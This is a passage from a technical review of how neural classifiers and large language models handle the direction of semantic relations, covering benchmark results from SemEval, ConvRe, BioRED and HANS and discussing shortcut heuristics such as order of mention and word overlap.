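The gap of about eight points between the last two rows roughly measures how often the network misjudged the direction. If 89.2 is its score for recognising the relation alone, then 81.3 means it also got the direction right in about 91% of the cases where it recognised the relation.

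The assignment gives away part of the answer, so the gap doesn't measure how much better grammar would help. Specifying which noun is the subject removes the choice between Cause-Effect(e1,e2) and Cause-Effect(e2,e1), which reduces the 19 labels to 10. This would improve even a classifier that could otherwise only guess the direction. Xu and colleagues therefore call 89.2 an upper bound.

The network received the same kind of parse in all three conditions. When the assignment was hidden throughout, the path still included the grammatical subject and object, but the network scored ten points below the upper bound. This is some evidence that a network given grammar doesn't necessarily use it fully, although parser errors may explain part of the gap.

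Xu and colleagues then added the reversed paths to the training data as examples of no relation. F1 rose from 81.9 to 84.0, or from 83.7 to 85.6 with extra lexical features. Having more negative examples doesn't fully explain the gain, because on the held-out sentences, F1 was 85.4 with 6,586 reversed paths, about two points higher than with 8,000 random negative examples from the New York Times.

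This network classifies both the path from e1 to e2 and the path from e2 to e1. If it classifies both as Other, its answer is Other. Otherwise, it picks the relation in which it is most confident and takes the noun at the start of that path as the subject. In the direction test, exchanging the markers only changes which path counts as the first, so the answer automatically becomes its converse. Without the lexical features, the network has no information about which noun comes earlier in the sentence, so it can't follow the order-of-mention rule. It can still rely on how the nouns are usually related, for instance that bottles contain honey.

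### Which argument goes first

Lee, Dernoncourt and Szolovits (2017), in *MIT at SemEval-2017 Task 10*, compared several ways of presenting the order of the arguments. The task was to find synonyms and hyponyms in scientific articles. (A hyponym is a more specific term, as "dog" is of "animal".) They only paired entities of the same type, so types couldn't reveal the direction. Their network had no parse, but for every word it had the distance to each argument. The scores are averages over ten runs on development data:

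| Order in training | What the network learns from "A dog is an animal" | Hyponym F1 | Synonym F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order only | (dog, animal) is "hyponym" | 13.2 | 70.3 | 30.6 |
| Correct order plus reversed negatives | also, (animal, dog) is "none" | 19.6 | 78.8 | 40.4 |
| Order in the text | (dog, animal) is "hyponym" | 28.3 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| Both orders | (dog, animal) is "hyponym", (animal, dog) is "hypernym" | 27.9 | 76.9 | 44.4 |

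When entities are paired in text order, a sentence that mentions "animal" before "dog" produces the pair (animal, dog) with the label "hypernym". Lee and colleagues added this label as the converse of "hyponym".

Training only on pairs in the correct order gave the worst results. The correct order is unknown at test time, so the network has to classify pairs in both orders after training on only one. Performance dropped even on the synonym relation, which is symmetric, presumably because the training data contained no reversed synonym pairs. Adding reversed pairs as negatives, as Xu and colleagues had done, recovered much of the loss, and giving the reversed pair a separate label worked better still.

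These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose network improved by two points when it had the assignment in training but not in testing. The inputs may explain the difference. A reversed dependency path has its links in a different order, which could help a network detect the reversal. There were also only 420 training examples in the hyponym data.

Lee and colleagues won the competition with text order, the convention also used in SemEval-2010 Task 8, and scored 64.5 on the test set. Unfamiliar orders did little harm to their text-order network, whose micro-F1 fell only from 44.1 to 42.5 when they tested it in both orders.

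### A parse tree without subjects and objects

C-GCN works on dependency trees, but Lyu and colleagues found that it got only 24% of the paired samples right when they exchanged the markers. This suggests that supplying grammar does not solve the problem, although the network's design weakens this evidence.

C-GCN keeps the words on the shortest path and those directly attached to it, so that a word such as "not" survives. In each layer, word i then receives information from the words linked to it:

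hᵢ′ = f( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W hⱼ / dᵢ + b ).

Here hⱼ is the current vector of word j, and W and b are learned weights. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are linked or are the same word, and 0 otherwise. The sum is divided by dᵢ, the number of words that contribute to it, and f is a nonlinear function. Since Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ and W is the same for every link, the formula does not include a link's direction or label. In the sentence about the singer, the update for "caused" multiplies the vectors of "singer" and "commotion" by the same W.

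C-GCN therefore never received the part of the parse that distinguishes subject from object. It could still learn the direction of a relation, because an earlier layer processes the words in order and the output layers have separate slots for the two entities. Its poor result shows that an unlabeled parse tree isn't enough, but not that a network would make no use of subject and object labels if it had them.

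Zhang and colleagues tried giving their model separate weights for links going up and down the parse tree, which brought no improvement, and adjustments for the type of link, which made the scores worse. They suggest that the words already carry the needed information, since "A's son, B" and "B's son, A" differ in which name has the possessive ending. But they tested these versions only on ordinary benchmarks, and the extra information might have mattered more on sentences with the entity markers exchanged.

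The same limitation applies to a later study of BERT. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added automatic parses to BERT in two ways and tested both on TACRED with corrected labels. Processing the tree after BERT's last layer raised F1 from 77.1 to 77.4. Feeding the tree into BERT's attention layers lowered F1 to 72.5, a drop they suspect is related to TACRED's long sentences.

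Parses made by people helped far more in semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom for each verb, where they raised F1 from 87.5 to 91.0. Automatic parses brought little or no gain. Sachan and colleagues conclude that automatic parses largely repeat what BERT learned in pre-training. If so, training on relation classification doesn't require BERT to use the grammar it has already learned, and adding a parser wouldn't change that.

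### Grammar for large language models

With large language models, researchers have used grammatical structure to choose the examples in a prompt and to rewrite the prompt itself. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *AMR-RE*, do the former. They convert each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of events and things with labelled links for the parts they play. For a sentence about people who get joy from eating, a node for "source" connects the joy to the eating. The method works as follows:

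1. A parser builds the graph and finds the shortest path between the two entities.
2. A network turns the path into a vector.
3. The system retrieves the ten training examples with the most similar vectors.
4. GPT-4 receives these examples with their labels and classifies the new pair.

The retriever uses graphs to choose examples for GPT-4, but the prompt does not include the graphs. On SemEval, GPT-4's micro-F1 was 67.8 with random examples, 80.3 with examples chosen by sentence and entity similarity, and 84.7 with examples chosen by graph. When the retriever was trained on relation labels, the score was 91.5 without graphs and 92.0 with them.

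The half-point gain is fragile. Han and colleagues tried four versions of their method and report the best for each dataset. With the trained retriever, two of the four scored below the 91.5 of the system without graphs. The larger gain with the untrained retriever is more convincing, since three of the four versions beat the comparison system.

Neither gain shows that GPT-4 identified the roles better. Han and colleagues list nine SemEval relations and report no separate score for direction. Their best SemEval version also averages the vectors along the path, which gives the same result from either end. Unless the encoder's vectors preserve the direction, the retriever will choose mostly the same examples for a pair and its reverse. The version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

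*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEPTH, which puts grammar into the prompt to stop models from inventing relations. With a plain prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 named a relation for 1,430 of 1,475 unrelated pairs in SciERC's computer science abstracts. In DEPTH, a parser finds the shortest dependency path between the two entities, and the language model then shortens the sentence around that path and describes the path in words. A fine-tuned model classifies the pair from both texts. DEPTH then reviews its answers for all pairs in the sentence together.

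The full system named a relation for 12.6% of the unrelated pairs. Without the parsing components, it did so for 21.9%, or roughly 140 more false relations, and F1 for deciding whether a relation exists fell from 83.1 to 74.4. Of the results on supplied grammar, this one bears most directly on the event heuristic because it concerns unrelated pairs. But Yang and colleagues removed the shortened sentence and the description of the path together, so the benefit may have come mainly from having fewer distracting words, which would help even a classifier that ignores roles.

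DEPTH doesn't test direction either. Its SciERC prompt tells the model to assume that every asymmetric relation runs from the second entity to the first, and its version of SemEval has ten labels instead of 19.

Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) tested roles more directly in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to label semantic roles with and without a dependency parse in the prompt. Semantic roles differ from grammatical subject and object. In "The model was fine-tuned by engineers", the model is the grammatical subject, but the engineers are the agent.

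Adding a parse to the prompt raised F1 from 42.2 to 44.3. (The published precision and recall give 40.3 for the first figure, so the gain may be nearer four points.) According to Youm and colleagues, the parse helped the model find where phrases begin and end, rather than choose the right role. In a sentence saying that fruit with a hint of black showing through its red skin "fetches the best price", the model gave the agent role to the right noun both times, but it labelled only the word "Fruit" without the parse and the whole phrase with it. Fine-tuned BERT-style encoders scored 86 to 87 on the same data, so examples with role labels helped far more than a parse in the prompt.

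### Direction labels for a thousand abstracts

Role labels can also serve as training targets. BioRED, the biomedical corpus with separate direction labels, did not originally have them. It recorded, for example, that the gene SAA and MAP kinases are positively correlated, but not that SAA activates the kinases. *Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality* describes how two annotators added 10,864 direction labels to the corpus's 1,000 abstracts. They agreed in 90% of cases on the 50 abstracts that both annotated.

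The researchers trained a BERT-based network to predict the relation type, the direction and whether the finding is new. They also fine-tuned two language models for comparison:

| Model | F1, relation type | F1, type and direction | Share with correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based network | 56.1 | 48.6 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 50.0 | 42.8 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 47.8 | 40.8 | 85% |
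| Llama 3.2 11B, no training | 10.1 | 5.2 | 51% |

The last column is the second score divided by the first. Both scores count the same predictions against the same relations, so the ratio is the share of correctly typed relations that also have the right direction. Training on direction labels evidently works, since Llama's share rose from about half to 85%. Most of the remaining errors concern the relation itself. (Both language models are old by now, so the figures don't describe current ones.)

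A share of 87% doesn't establish that the network reads roles. In "dexamethasone-induced hypertension", the types are nearly enough to give the direction, because drugs cause diseases far more often than the reverse. Accounting for direction lowered performance most for pairs of genes (by 15%) and pairs of a chemical and a gene (by 11%). Two genes have the same type, so one would expect this pattern from a network that relies on types. The researchers instead explain it by the vague labels that many of these pairs have, such as "Association", whose direction is hard to determine from the text. They don't report a baseline that always chooses the usual direction for each pair of types, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

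Training with direction labels also did little to improve the rest of the task. BioREx, an earlier network trained without them, scored 55.7 on relation type. The new network scored 56.1, but it also had other improvements.

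## Large language models and the direction of relations

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on a relation classification benchmark and learned shortcuts that worked on it. A large language model that answers from a prompt has usually had no such training. It hasn't been trained to classify 8,000 sentences in which e1 always comes first, so it is less likely to follow the order-of-mention rule.

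A large language model can still get the direction of a relation wrong, either because it misreads who did what in the sentence or because it reads the sentence correctly but misunderstands which way the label points. If the marked pair is a son and his father, for example, the label "child" could mean that the first person is the child or that the second is. Several of the tests on prompted models do not separate these two kinds of error.

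### A relation with its meaning reversed

*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConvRe, an early test that changed the definitions of relations. The benchmark has 1,240 triples with 17 relations from public knowledge graphs. Each prompt begins with a definition. The triple (x, has part, y) usually indicates that x has a part called y, but in the reversed version it indicates that y has a part called x.

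The model is then given an incomplete triple such as (?, has part, hilt) and chooses between "Find an entity that has a part called hilt" and "Find an entity that is a part of hilt". Under the reversed definition, the second answer is correct. In another task, the model is given a phrase and chooses the matching triple. Qi and colleagues looked for relations in which either argument could plausibly fill either role, so that entity types wouldn't reveal the answer. They avoided "native language", for example, because a language can't have a native language.

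The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, without examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Usual definition | Reversed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Triple to phrase | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| Triple to phrase, one answer reworded | 93.5 | 16.4 |
| Phrase to triple | 93.6 | 17.1 |
| Phrase to triple, question reworded | 95.3 | 14.4 |

Across the model families, larger models tended to do better with the usual definitions and worse with the reversed ones. Qi and colleagues suspect that larger models learn stronger associations in pre-training, which override the definition in the prompt.

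A model that couldn't tell the two directions apart would score about 50% under either definition. GPT-4 scored far below that under the new definition because it chose the answer that fits the usual meaning in roughly four out of five cases or more. It therefore distinguished the directions but failed to apply the new definition. Similar wording may also have contributed to the errors, since the wrong answer about the hilt repeats "has a part called" from the definition.

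ConvRe therefore mainly tests whether a model follows an unfamiliar definition. It contains no sentence about a sword and a hilt from which the model must work out the roles. The result still matters for databases that define a relation in an unusual direction, because relying on the familiar meaning is then a shortcut that produces the wrong triple.

Better prompts largely removed the problem on one task. With three worked examples, a warning about the order of the entities and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's score on turning triples into phrases rose from below 20% to above 90% on a subset of 328 triples. Results on the reverse task were less consistent. Qi and colleagues also replaced the relation names with the neutral "relation R". Most models still scored around 50% or lower in the hardest settings, so familiar names don't fully explain the problem.

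### Two questions about every sentence

*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (August 2026) is closer to relation classification because its questions are about sentences. The researchers took sentences from FewRel and from TekGen, a collection that pairs Wikidata triples with text. After checking the entity pairs against Wikidata, they had 5,457 sentences and 27 relation labels.

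For each sentence, the model answers two questions, one for each order of the entities, by choosing between a relation, its converse and a random unrelated relation. The researchers shuffled the options and tested, without examples, five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran every test with and without Wikidata's descriptions of the relations. They also repeated the tests with the original names replaced by invented ones, and with the placeholders XXX and YYY.

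The table gives macro-F1 on the FewRel sentences with the original names. "Head" and "tail" are the dataset's terms for the two entities of a triple.

| Model | Head to tail, no descriptions | Tail to head, no descriptions | Head to tail, with descriptions | Tail to head, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
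| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 48.5 |

Averaged over models, prompts and pairs of relations, the scores on FewRel are 35.0 from head to tail and 54.1 from tail to head. The difference is statistically significant. On TekGen the averages are 56.4 and 54.6, and the difference is not. (These figures average the scores of individual relation pairs, so they don't match the averages of the table's columns.)

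The small overall difference between directions on TekGen is misleading, because each direction scores higher in some cases and the differences cancel out. For a given model, prompt and pair of relations, the two directions differ by an average of 43 points on TekGen, compared with 30 on FewRel. The researchers conclude that the effect of direction depends on the dataset, but these figures suggest that it is large in both. However, the TekGen averages cover 16 pairs of relations, four of which have no sentences in the benchmark, and it is unclear how those four entered the calculation.

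The average difference on FewRel may not mean much either. It comes from only seven pairs of relations, and nothing about being listed as the head makes a question harder. A model that tends to answer "child" rather than "father" regardless of the order will be right in one direction and wrong in the other. Such tendencies could produce a gap like that between 35.0 and 54.1, depending on which labels fall in which direction.

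A model with a fixed preference like this behaves much like the event heuristic, since its answer doesn't change when the entities swap places. The benchmark has both questions for every sentence, so one could count how often this happens, as Lyu and colleagues did with exchanged markers, but the published scores cover each direction separately.

The effect of names is also hard to interpret. On FewRel without descriptions, the average fell from 42.5 with the original names to 39.6 with invented ones and 37.7 with placeholders. On TekGen, neither change caused a drop of more than 2.4 points. That would fit a modest benefit from recognising famous people, but the results for individual models were erratic. Qwen2.5's tail-to-head score on FewRel with descriptions fell from 69.6 to 14.4 with invented names, but was 53.4 with placeholders. If the loss of recognisable names explained the drop,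 placeholders should have lowered the score at least as much.

The researchers point out that their software left some names unchanged and may have made some sentences unnatural. A new name can also suggest a different sex from the original, which matters when the options include "father" or "mother". The researchers don't claim to have shown memorisation.

### When "child" can mean "has a child"

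A model that guessed among three options would be right a third of the time. So would a model that always chose A, because the researchers shuffled the options. Macro-F1 can be somewhat lower than accuracy, but Qwen2.5's score of 0.9 and Mistral's 2.3 are much too low to result from guessing.

One possibility is a formatting problem, in which the scoring program failed to recognise most of the answers. The other is systematic inversion, in which the model nearly always chose the converse of the expected label. Macro-F1 alone can't distinguish between them, but counting how often each model chose the converse, chose the unrelated relation or gave no readable answer would.

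The researchers' own example shows how inversion could arise. Its sentence begins "Niels Bohr and his son Aage", and the question is about the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr. The expected answer is "child", which fits the reading "Aage is the child of Niels Bohr". But the version with descriptions defines "child" as "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". With Aage as subject, that would make Niels his son. It defines "father" as "male parent of the subject", so the correct answer by the supplied definitions is "father".

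Each convention is reasonable, and the trouble comes from mixing them. Let a be the share of sentences in which a model correctly works out who is who, and let q be the share of expected answers that follow the opposite convention to the model's. Leaving aside the unrelated option, the model's expected score is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q.

The first term counts sentences that the model reads correctly and whose label follows its convention. The second counts sentences that the model misreads and whose label goes against that convention, so the model's answer still matches the label.

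| Share of clashing labels (q) | Score of a model that reads 95% correctly | Score of a model that reads 60% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 60 |
| 25% | 72.5 | 55 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 5 | 40 |

When half of the labels clash, the score does not indicate how well the model reads. When more than half clash, models that read better score worse, and a model that reads almost perfectly can score close to zero.

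A single printed example doesn't show how many labels conflict with the descriptions, and the results with descriptions suggest that the example may not be typical. Adding descriptions raised Qwen2.5's score from 0.9 to 24.9 in one direction and from 2.7 to 69.6 in the other. If the whole benchmark were like the example, descriptions should have lowered the scores of models that follow them. The increase could mean that most labels agree with the descriptions and that Qwen2.5 used the everyday reading until it was given the descriptions. The longer prompt may instead have fixed a formatting problem.

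The absolute scores are therefore weak evidence about whether these models can identify the roles of entities. A consistent clash would lower the scores for both directions alike, so it wouldn't by itself explain the differences between them. But those differences could come from preferences for certain labels as easily as from misreading.

A model may also answer "no relation" because the right label is missing from its options. *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (Aguda, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from financial reports in which a model chose "no relation" even though its reasoning included "owner of" or "shareholder of" as a better answer, neither of which was an option. On this data, when the prompt allowed suggestions, GPT-4 mentioned a more suitable relation in about 40% of the cases where it chose the least incorrect option. So a model that answers "no relation"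 to a reversed pair may have failed to identify how the entities are related, or it may have identified the relation but had no label for the converse.

### Dictionary definitions in both orders

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (October 2026) includes more recent models. Its 3,069 pairs of word senses come from WordNet and similar dictionaries, and each pair has definitions in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. A model is scored as correct on a pair only if it names the relation between the two definitions correctly in both orders. The relations are antonymy (day and night), hypernymy (bird and animal) and holonymy (a whole and its part), together with the converses of the last two.

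The researchers tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They turned reasoning off and allowed only a one-digit answer, because they wanted to measure what the models know without deliberation. These are the F1 scores without examples:

| Model | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .72 | .72 | .01 | .48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .44 | .68 | .18 | .43 |
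| Gemma 4 31B | .57 | .71 | .04 | .44 |
| Small network trained on the task | .24 | .49 | .31 | .35 |
| Random answers | .00 | .26 | .01 | .09 |

No model reached an average of .50, with or without examples. The averages are a poor measure of direction, though, because low scores on holonymy pull them down. On holonymy, the models mostly chose the wrong kind of relation, often treating a part as a type of the whole.

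Without examples in the prompt, the 17 models on average labeled 22% of hypernymy pairs correctly in both orders and 39% in only one. Of the pairs labeled correctly in only one order, 68% received the same label in both, as if a bird could be a kind of animal and an animal a kind of bird. With five examples, this share rose to 74%. The event heuristic likewise gives the same answer when the arguments are swapped.

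A misunderstanding of the labels explains little of this. A model that treated "hypernym" as the label for the more specific term would be wrong in both orders, but only about 4% of the hypernymy pairs showed this pattern (roughly estimated by multiplying two published averages). In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced technical terms with plain phrases such as "is a part of", and the scores hardly changed.

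The averages give small models as much weight as large ones. Luna's .72 on hypernymy means that it usually got both orders right, so it has the problem much less than the average suggests. The task also differs from relation classification because two definitions don't state how the things they define are related, so the model has to supply the relation itself. A model could have trouble judging whether one technical term is broader than another and still have no difficulty with a sentence that states the relation.

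### Traces of direction inside the models

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (March 2026), Diera and Scherp looked for the direction of relations in the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They placed pairs of words in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". They then trained a probe on each layer to distinguish synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (dog and animal), hyponyms (dog and beagle) and unrelated words.

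In Llama, the probe recognised up to 75% of the hypernym pairs and 84% of the hyponym pairs. In Pythia, the smallest model, the figures were 54% and 58%. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%. Llama's vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about which word is more general.

Diera and Scherp then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the features that mattered most to the probe and either switched them off or added them to pairs of unrelated words. Hyponymy depended on a few features and was easy to disrupt. Hypernymy was easy to strengthen but hard to remove, which suggests that the model stores it in several places.

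This is an asymmetry between two directions of the same relation, but it concerns word meanings rather than the roles that a sentence assigns. The hypernym and hyponym sets also had no pairs in common, so the probe never had to distinguish (dog, animal) from (animal, dog). The interventions changed the probe's answers, but Diera and Scherp do not claim that they would change what the model writes, so the experiment leaves open whether Llama uses this information when it classifies relations.

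### Direction errors in scientific papers

The event heuristic and similar heuristics would do the most harm when a system has to classify many pairs in real text. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, built two datasets of such pairs from papers on language technology. One of their relations is a directed comparison, in which the first method outperforms the second. About 90% of the 15,575 pairs from abstracts are unrelated.

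Zhang and Zhang count direction errors separately, using reversed pairs from relations such as "part of". On the abstracts, fine-tuned versions of T5 (3 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion) made fewer of these errors than RE-SciBERT, a smaller classifier that uses entity markers. On the full papers, the chat version of LLaMA 2 made the fewest. The models compared were fine-tuned, so the results don't measure how often a prompted model gets the direction wrong.

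An example from Zhang and Zhang shows how hard it is to tell from a correct label whether a model has identified the direction of a relation. A sentence states that a method called Struct-LP improved on the baseline, "but not as well as G-Re-Rank". With G-Re-Rank as the first entity, T5 correctly answered "directed comparison", while RE-SciBERT found no relation. Zhang and Zhang take this as a case in which T5 identified the direction. But the explanation that T5 generated mentions only that the two methods "are directly compared in terms of their performance", not which one is better. A model that recognised only a comparison could have given the same label. Reversing the order of the entities would have tested whether T5 also recognised the direction.

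They also prompted GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Its macro-F1 on the abstracts was 23.8, compared with 74.1 for the fine-tuned T5. Averaged over the labels, it found 63.8% of the true cases with a precision of only 20.6%, so it named far too many relations. Some of these false answers may be reversed pairs, and others may be pairs in sentences that relate different entities. Without a breakdown of the errors, these can't be distinguished from disagreement about what counts as "used for" or "part of".

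### Training a model to reason about the label

If prompted models lack practice with the labels, training them to reason from the definitions could help. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *R1-RE*, tried this with Qwen2.5 7B, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers without showing it how to reach them:

1. The prompt contains the annotators' guidelines, a sentence with two marked entities and an explanation of direction. For instance, Product-Producer(e1,e2) means that e1 is a product of e2.
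2. The model writes several answers, each with its reasoning.
3. A program gives 3 points for a correct label, −0.5 for a wrong one and −3 for an answer in an unusable format.
4. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of the push in step 4 depends on the advantage of answer i,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of four answers are correct, the rewards are 3, 3, −0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation 1.75, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones of −1.

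Dai and colleagues trained one model on SemEval and one on MDKG, a private dataset about mental illness, then tested each on the other dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, including direction.

| Training | Trained on MDKG, tested on SemEval | Trained on SemEval, tested on MDKG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.3 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.5 | 65.8 |

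Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the dataset used for training (92.4 against 91.8 on SemEval). Reinforcement learning therefore has an advantage only on unfamiliar relations, where a classifier can't rely on patterns memorised from the training sentences. That is encouraging, since the output layers of BERT classifiers can't be applied to labels that weren't in their training data.

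It doesn't follow that the model learned to read roles. The program in step 3 checks only the final label, so the reward, like the usual loss, doesn't depend on how the model reached it. On SemEval, a chain of reasoning that finds "caused by" and concludes (e2,e1) earns 3 points whether or not the model checked which noun carries which marker. An answer with the right relation but the wrong direction loses as much as a completely wrong one, so the model gets no specific signal about direction.

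Dai and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as "genuinely human-like" because the model now identifies the entities and compares candidate relations with the guidelines before it decides. The written reasoning in their examples fits this description. Swapping the entity markers would show whether the model's answer depends on that reasoning.

### Frontier models on SemEval

Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to the best ones. The closest thing to a direction test of frontier models is *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the SemEval test set. The prompt listed the allowed labels but included no examples, and the models ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning. The frontier models reached about 0.70 on the official direction-aware score, compared with 0.88 for small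 models fine-tuned on relation data.

This gives a rough lower limit on how often the two models get the direction right. Suppose they recognise the relation in a share R of the sentences and get the direction right in a share D of those. If we treat the score as a share of correct answers, R × D is about 0.70. Since R can't exceed 1, D must be at least about 0.70, and it is higher if the models also confuse some relations.

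The models probably confuse some relations because the label names alone don't convey SemEval's fine distinctions, such as between Content-Container and Entity-Destination. Results from Dai and colleagues also suggest this. When they included the guidelines in the prompt, three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labelled 80 to 81% of 500 SemEval sentences correctly. The two experiments used different measures and samples, so the ten-point difference is only suggestive.

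As with the BERT classifiers, an ordinary SemEval score can hide a reliance on wording. There appears to be no published test of a frontier model from late 2026 on SemEval with exchanged markers, on CRE, or on sentences that state the same relation twice in opposite orders. The tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 also leave out reasoning, although people often use it for difficult tasks and it made a large difference to GPT-4's results on ConvRe.

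The exchanged test would need only 2,717 short sentences and their copies. The prompt should spell out each direction ("the first marked noun is the cause") to avoid the confusion over "child", and the results should separate unchanged answers from other errors. Dai and colleagues suspect that proprietary models' pre-training data included SemEval's answers, because these models scored 10 to 15 points higher on it than on the private MDKG. MDKG may just be harder. The exchanged test would help to check, because a model that had memorised a sentence's published label would tend to repeat it after the markers were swapped.

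## The same pattern in other tasks

Word overlap can mislead a classifier in much the same way as the event heuristic, even in tasks without marked entities. In natural language inference, the task behind the MNLI sentence pairs, a model judges whether one sentence (the premise) entails, or implies, another (the hypothesis). The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't, although it contains the same words as the first premise.

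### Inference between sentences that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the challenge set HANS to find out whether classifiers answer "entailment" just because the words match. They tested three heuristics, each a special case of the one above it:

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where it fails | MNLI examples for | MNLI examples against |
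|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

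The last two columns count examples in the MNLI training data, and each count includes the rows below it. Only 261 examples go against the heuristics, and 133 of them are weak evidence because the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can fit these 133 and still use the heuristics elsewhere if it learns a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when the premise has such a negation.

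HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the heuristic gives the wrong answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose words so that any of the people could plausibly do any of the actions to any other. A model therefore can't guess the answer from plausibility, much as it can't use the type heuristic when the entities have the same type.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, it got 95 to 99% of the entailment pairs right, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailment pairs for the three heuristics. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), it scored 0%. The sentences aren't especially hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers 76%, with almost the same score on both kinds of pair. A network given a parse tree with each sentence still got only 2 to 11% of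 the non-entailment pairs right, so here too supplying grammar was not enough.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data, because BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. They added 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS to MNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. BERT's scores then rounded to 100% on both kinds of pair for all three heuristics, and its MNLI score didn't fall.

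They also left some sentence types out of the added examples to test whether BERT could generalize. It got every subject-object swap right even when the added examples contained none. But when the only passives in the added examples had an entailed hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passives with a non-entailed one, and vice versa. It had apparently learned to associate passive premises with a label, which is also a risk when retraining on half of CRE.

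### One benchmark score, many results on HANS

The result for a single trained network can be misleading. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS sentences that exchange subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

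This weakens the comparison of designs in the direction test, where Lyu and colleagues reported one figure per classifier. The 44-point gap between EM-ES large and EM-C large on paired samples is smaller than the gap between the best and worst of the 100 networks. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences between designs, since EM-ES and R-BERT both beat EM-C at both sizes, but the exact gaps are unreliable without repeated runs.

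Networks trained in the ordinary way still have the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava reported in August 2026 that BERT correctly classified only 9.5% of the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap. When they trained a version to rely less on the cues their method had found, the score rose to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across three runs. Larger networks do somewhat better. On HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%, Korakakis and colleagues measured 73.8% for BERT large and 78.9% for a 3-billion-parameter T5. Their training method, which mixes in the vectors of exceptional examples, raised T5 to 84.5%.

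Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted large language models with HANS sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for pairs with entailment and then for pairs without:

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
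| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, three MNLI examples | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |

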